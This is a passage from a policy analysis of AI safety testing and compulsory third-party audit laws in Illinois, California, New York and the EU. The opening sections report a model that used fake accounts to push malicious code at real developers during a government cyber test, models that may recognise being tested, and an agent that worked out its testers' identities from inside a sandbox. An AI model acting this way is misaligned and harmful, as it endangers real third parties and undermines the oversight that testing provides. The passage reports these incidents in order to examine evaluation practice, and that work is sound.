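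Both accounts describe Mythos 5 as the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the accounts differ on why newer models did better. One explanation is better training. The other, which would be much less reassuring, is that the newer models realised they were being tested.

AISI had built the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each could have blamed the other. They largely did not, and both published facts that reflect badly on themselves. AISI's reassurance that the test conditions did not reflect how companies make frontier models available to the public is more open to question. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the safety classifiers built into its public version, so those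 organisations use the model under conditions closer to AISI's test than the public does.

In August AISI said it intended to have the incident reviewed independently by METR, which had built neither the test nor the model. It said the two organisations were still working out the scope of the review.

### Testers need safety protocols too

AISI's practice of allowing internet access was reasonable for weaker models, but AISI says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Developers' safety frameworks fail in the same way when a rule written for one generation of models stays in force for the next.

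AISI had some warning. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, the isolated environments used for testing, had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was. The agent did not attack anyone, but the incident showed that agents could learn more about their surroundings than the testers intended.

The problem also occurs outside government. Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking tests built by the same evaluation partner. The partner told Claude in the tests that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. At AISI the connection was intentional, so better configuration alone would not have prevented both kinds of incident.

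AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is adding finer controls on what agents can reach online and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. By August it had searched about 40,000 transcripts of old tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

Tighter controls can make a model look safer than it is, because an agent that cannot reach the internet may fail at something a real attacker could use it to do. Testers could reduce this problem by building realistic copies of websites and software projects, but they rarely have time to do so before a release.

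AISI wrote its own protocol, discovered the breach itself and decided what to change. Outsiders distrust developers because they check themselves in the same way. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. A developer could insist on minimum precautions before it hands over a model with no safeguards, but if it set the conditions alone, it could also use them to keep out unwelcome testers. Common rules would be harder to abuse if several institutes and evaluators wrote them and someone outside the organisation running the test checked them.

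### State testers and private ones

State testers do not depend on developers for their next contract, which helps their independence. AISI published its findings about Mythos 5 and Astra even though it needs the cooperation of both developers. But a government may also want AI companies to invest in the country, or may have assured the public that its own policy is working. AISI is also close to ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. This gives the institute influence but less distance from the policies its findings might discredit.

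Secrecy can help a state tester. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon may take classified knowledge, which a non-profit would struggle to get. AISI can also work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. However, a government has more reasons than a private evaluator to keep results secret. ABC News reports that the American centre stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. It contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers publish crash-test results and set national standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". METR needs a developer's permission to publish some things, but it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times.

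An institute's skill at testing depends heavily on its funding. AISI has enough money to build its own cyber ranges and give away testing software that other evaluators can use. CAISSI's $10 million a year would pay for only a few of the more thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, which cost several million dollars each. Private evaluators are also small, but they can specialise. A government that wants broad coverage could hire them for the tasks its own staff cannot do.

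Private evaluators are also less exposed to changes of government. The Trump administration appointed a director to the American centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters argue that closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Both critics and supporters could be right, since a centre with a larger budget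 and direct access to the president may still be unable to publish results he dislikes.

Joint testing offers some protection, because a government that wanted to bury a finding would need its partner to stay silent too. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment in July 2026. It found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models at hacking, a result neither government would have wanted to hide.

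## Laws that require outside audits

A developer can ignore a voluntary pledge or refuse a government institute's request for a model, so since 2024 legislators in several American states have tried to require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Illinois was the first to succeed, in July 2026, but its audit requirement does not begin until 2028.

### How California and New York lost their audits

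The first major attempt to require outside audits was SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of very large models to write a safety protocol before training and to be able to shut a model down. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An Assembly committee proposed audits from 2028, but a late text of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, moved the date up to January 1, 2026. Auditors would have checked compliance with all these provisions, including the release ban, so a company could not have passed merely by following its own protocol.

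Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He also wanted rules based on more evidence about where the technology was heading. Neither objection was about the audit requirement, which was still in the bill when he vetoed it.

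Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended third-party assessments, among other measures. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much narrower and mainly required companies to disclose what they do. It had no audit requirement when it came before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) in July. The committee added yearly audits of whether developers had followed their own safety protocols. The audits would not start until 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

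The audit requirement lasted less than two months. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the September 2 text repeats the list of the committee's additions but leaves out the audits, so legislators had apparently removed them by then. A September 11 Assembly committee analysis lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". In the same round of changes, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

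Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three others opposed it unless legislators amended it. It is unclear which of them objected to audits. The September 2 analysis quotes the Chamber of Progress objecting to vague definitions and the burden of planning for speculative misuse.

Legislators also cut disclosure requirements about outside testing, a change that received less attention. The July text would have required a developer to publish how much access outside testers had before a release, whether they were independent, and what limits it had put on their speaking to the public or to officials. The final version requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which a company can provide in one sentence. Readers still depend on the company or the tester to volunteer details such as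 whether the tester had three days or three weeks.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act had also proposed a yearly audit at first, but the act no longer required one when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Its final text closely follows that of California's law, whose audit requirement had already been dropped.

### What the Illinois law requires

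In February 2025, Representative Daniel Didech introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), under which a "reputable third-party auditor" would have checked each year whether a developer had complied with its own protocol. Didech later became the House sponsor of SB 315. According to the legislative history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), that bill had been idle for a year when senators took it up again in May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

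Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on July 6. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it adds to "an emerging patchwork" of state rules. Most of it follows the laws in California and New York, but the outside audit requirement has "no analog" in either, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

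The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, requires outside audits of "large frontier developers". These are developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would be exempt from the audit, however powerful its model, unless its affiliates' revenues brought the total above $500 million. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about each model.

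A large developer must retain a third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies. The text sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public might not see a report until well into 2028 or later.

The company chooses and pays the auditor. The state does not have to approve the choice, but the law sets some conditions:

- The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
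- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other.
- The company may not make the payment, or its size, depend on the result.
- The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

An accounting firm could meet the first condition by hiring a few specialists. The second is harder to interpret because the act does not define "financial interest". It clearly bars a developer from owning shares in its auditor. It may or may not also bar the auditor from selling the developer consulting services, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. The act does not mention job offers or require companies to change auditors after a few years. An auditor who finds too many problems may also lose the client, as pollution auditors in Gujarat could under the old rules.

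The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. No private evaluator in the United States has had this legal right before. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. It's unclear whether "materials" includes the models themselves or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that it can't check the developer's test results without running the model, and the developer could answer that it has supplied the records.

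### An audit against the company's own rules

The auditor must judge whether the company complied with Section 10 of the act, which requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control.

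The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the security of model weights, the use of models inside the company and the use of third parties to assess risks. The act does not specify where any threshold should be or how well a safeguard has to work.

Suppose a company decides that a model is dangerous only if it can design a new pathogen without human help. Most biologists would probably set the threshold much lower, since a model that guides a novice through known steps could also contribute to a disaster. But if the company publishes its definition, tests its models against it and records the results, an auditor could find that it has complied. Similarly, a framework that says the company will use third parties "where appropriate" addresses outside testing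 but gives the auditor little to check. Such an audit is a legally required compliance review, and it has the same weakness as a voluntary one.

The law might encourage weaker promises. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, so its lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may consider". Several developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but a longer document can still contain fewer firm commitments.

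Section 10 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. An auditor who finds that a company published reassuring results and left out alarming ones could therefore report a violation, even if the framework didn't specify which results to publish. However, the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

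The other is a rule on revisions. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The auditor could confirm that the developer had published its reasons, but the act does not require anyone to assess whether they were good, and the developer doesn't need to consult anyone before making the change.

Auditors would have had a harder job under California's vetoed bill, because its "unreasonable risk" standard limited the danger itself. They might have disagreed about what the phrase meant, and a company could have faced a finding it couldn't have predicted. Illinois avoided that problem by letting each company set the standard it is audited against.

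### Models below the threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to pick out the most capable models, but it already misses some of them. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

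This would not exempt Anthropic from the audit, because a company counts as a frontier developer if it trains even one model above the threshold, and "most" implies that some of Anthropic's were. But the duties apply only to a company's "frontier models". A developer with one model above the threshold and four below it would need a framework only for the first, and would not have to publish risk assessments for the other four. The auditor would have no clear authority to ask why the developer had left them out.

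Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how the operations are counted. Illinois counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after the original run ends. Anthropic may have counted differently, in which case a few of its models could be above the legal threshold but below the one in Kaplan's statement. The act does not mention the computation a company uses for other models whose answers become training data. A developer could use a very large model to train a smaller one, which might be nearly as capable but fall outside the law.

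Better algorithms will widen the gap. Anthropic's safety policy uses an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start of 2026 would take a ninth as many, about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later, when the first Illinois audits are due.

Legislators would have to change the number themselves, though an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general change it by regulation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. Illinois's emergency management agency will publish its first report on that state's law, with any recommended amendments, by January 2029. In a guide to implementing California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat which companies it should cover as one of the choices that will determine how the state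 manages AI risks for years.

OpenAI has called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, Xinhua reports. These rules would apply to models based on what they can do, which is closer to what legislators care about. But a company can estimate how much computation a model's training will take before it starts, whereas it learns what the model can do from tests that it usually runs itself. A law could cover any model that exceeds either a computing threshold or a set score on tests that an outside body chooses.

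### What the public will see and what violations cost

The auditor's signed report must contain:

- whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out;
- the people involved in the audit and any conflicts of interest;
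- the methods used and the kinds of information examined.

A reader could learn from the last item whether the auditor tested models and interviewed staff or only read policies. Companies that commission voluntary reviews need not disclose this.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The company decides what to remove. The auditor has no formal say and may be bound by a confidentiality agreement. The law also does not give the auditor a right to comment publicly on the redactions, as METR did on Anthropic's.

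State officials also receive the redacted copy. If the attorney general, who enforces the law, asks to see the report, the company has to grant access "with redactions", so the attorney general will not routinely see the most sensitive parts of the evidence. Another clause exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests if the state obtains them, so legislators evidently expected that it would obtain some, perhaps through an investigation.

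An auditor who believed a company was hiding a violation behind its redactions might not be protected for reporting it. The act's whistleblower section protects the developer's own employees who work on serious risks, and does not mention outside auditors. California's July 2025 draft would have forbidden contracts that stopped outside assessors from telling the attorney general about certain problems. Legislators later removed contractors from the draft's whistleblower protections.

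Only the attorney general can sue. A developer that fails to hire an auditor, publish a required document, report a serious incident or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These amounts are small for the companies concerned. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.01% of that revenue.

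The penalties are also small compared with the price of an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so a company that refused to hire an auditor could pay no more in its first year than one that obeyed the law. Few large companies are likely to refuse, because refusal would be public and embarrassing and the maximum penalty would triple for the next violation. But the penalty seems too low to make a company buy a better audit than the minimum.

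An unfavourable report carries no penalty in itself. If it shows that the company broke its framework, the attorney general can use it as evidence, and the company can dispute it in court. The company does not have to adopt or answer the auditor's recommendations. The auditor and the attorney general cannot use this law to stop a release while they disagree with the company.

### California's rules for auditors

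In September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills about auditors. The first, SB 813, deals with independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for recognising them.

The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, its independence from the companies it assesses and how it manages conflicts of interest. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for instance over misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity. Verifiers may charge developers market rates as long as payment does not depend on the result. Each verifier must report its methods and any relevant funding changes to the agency and the legislature every year.

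SB 813 states that nobody has to hire a verifier or be audited to develop or sell an AI system in California, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could suggest otherwise. The law offers a modest incentive to be audited. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could present a good audit as evidence that it had been careful, but a lenient auditor's report might also help it in court.

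An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum. The final text has neither. The agency will instead consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove offenders and refer them to the attorney general. Licensed accountants, whom another state board already regulates, are exempt from some of the requirements if they meet certain conditions.

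Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company, and barred them from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version replaced these fixed periods with a general ban on interests or relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. That ban could cover more situations, such as a family connection, but it is easier to dispute than a fixed period. With no set waiting period, an auditor could start negotiating for a job with a company days after finishing its audit.

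Illinois therefore requires companies to hire auditors but does little to vet them, while California will vet auditors without requiring companies to hire them. The two laws could complement each other, since most frontier developers are based in California. An Illinois audit would cover many of the same duties as SB 53, and from 2029 an audit used for both Illinois law and SB 53 would probably need a registered auditor. Virginia's legislators have also considered independent verification, in a bill called HB 797.

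### The European alternative

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. This makes the EU better placed to deal with models like the ones Kaplan described. In the example where efficiency triples each year, the model that would take only 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train by 2028 would still be just above the European threshold.

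The act requires companies to evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks. The commitment to use an outside evaluator is in the EU's Code of Practice, not the act, and companies that don't sign the code have to show another way that they comply with the act.

Signatories of the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if it has searched early and properly for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days, close to the four weeks that the think tank interface had suggested.

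Outsiders can easily verify a shortage of evaluators by looking at the public call and asking who applied. The exemption for similarly safe models could do more damage. Small updates probably don't need a new outside evaluation each time, but the developer is the first to judge whether the new model is no more dangerous, and the developer's own tests may have missed something.

European evaluators test the model itself, so they could find a danger that the company's framework leaves out and that an auditor in Illinois might miss. But they would not necessarily learn whether executives followed the framework when they approved the release.

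The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, a hundred times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

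The table compares the main laws.

| Law | Status | Who is covered | What outsiders do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers of very large models | Yearly audit, including of a ban on unreasonably risky releases | None in force |
| California SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Nothing compulsory; companies disclose how far evaluators were involved | $1 million |
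| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Nothing compulsory | $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Verifiers and auditors | Optional verification; compulsory registration of auditors from 2029 | Auditors can lose their registration |
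| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate models under the code, with two exemptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### Federal law and the states

Congress could replace all the state laws with one national rule, or it could forbid states to regulate AI and put no national rule in place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and six months later several states were pressing ahead with regulation, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report.

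On September 29, 2026, the day of the White House accord, senators blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Federal law therefore still did not require American developers to hire outside auditors.

Illinois prepared for a federal law by allowing developers to comply with it instead. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent only if it requires reports of serious incidents and independent third-party audits that are at least about as strict as the state's own. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also violates the Illinois act.

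Illinois could fine a developer that elected to follow designated federal guidance and then ignored it, even though federal guidance often carries no penalty of its own. The White House accord probably would not qualify, even if a court accepted it as a guidance document, because its four promises include outside auditors but no duty to report incidents to a government.

To count as equivalent to the Illinois law, a federal rule must require audits of a company's incident reporting. Oddly, the state's own auditors check compliance only with Section 10, and the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. They would examine how the company's framework deals with incidents, but not necessarily whether the company told the state about each one within the required 72 hours.

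If Congress overrides the states, it could create a national audit requirement with a lower computing threshold and larger fines, which would be stronger than anything the states have passed. But a law that only forbade state regulation would cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Industry groups mainly complained that the California bills came too early. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" in testimony reported by Citizen Portal. She argued that there was no objective way yet to judge an auditor's quality, and that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust".

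Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist for AI safety. Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company and both claim to have followed best practice.

There are also arguments against waiting. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, told the same hearing that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". Professional standards also tend to develop through practice. The disagreement is mostly about how long to wait. California's committee chose 2030 for its abandoned audit requirement, Illinois chose 2028, and the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Those companies will find it hard to argue that the Illinois deadline is impossible, since they accepted an earlier one. Legislators could also publish the first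 year's audits without penalties, so that auditors and companies could correct their methods before a bad result had legal consequences.

*Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (Reed, 2026) reports that critics of the Illinois law also said it would harm innovation and that it "picks winners". Compulsory paperwork often favours large companies, which can spread its cost over more sales, but this audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Even a $1 million audit would cost the smallest of them 0.2% of a year's revenue. Senior engineers' time and the risk of leaks would add to the burden. Small competitors would bear none of it, so if the law favours anyone, it favours companies just below the revenue threshold.

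States have to pay for enforcement as well. California's Justice Department expected to spend about $2 million a year and employ eight people to administer a late draft of SB 53, which apparently no longer required audits. A state office of that size could read audit reports but would struggle to repeat the auditors' work. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover its costs, so it could hire more staff without using taxpayer money.

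The objection that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for these laws than for AI regulation in general. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed these laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". SB 813 also requires California's agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, and Illinois bars its cities and counties from adding their own rules. Some differences remain, such as the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. But a company can meet both by using the shorter deadline, and one audit could serve several states if their legislators keep the wording aligned.

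More seriously, the public may mistake an audit for proof of safety. A company could truthfully announce that an independent auditor had found it in substantial compliance with the law, even if the auditor had not judged its danger thresholds or most of its models. California anticipated part of this problem by requiring a prominent notice that the state's criteria for verifiers are not an endorsement of any AI system. Illinois requires no such warning, though its auditors must describe what they examined.

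Legislators could reduce this risk without writing technical standards into law. They could require auditors to state whether they tested any models and which ones they left out. They could also ask for a separate opinion on whether the framework's thresholds and safeguards are adequate, and a negative opinion would carry no fine. A company would then have to publish an expert's criticism of its rules alongside the finding that it had followed them. Auditors would sometimes be wrong, and companies would complain of being judged by standards they had not agreed to, but companies could publish a reply.
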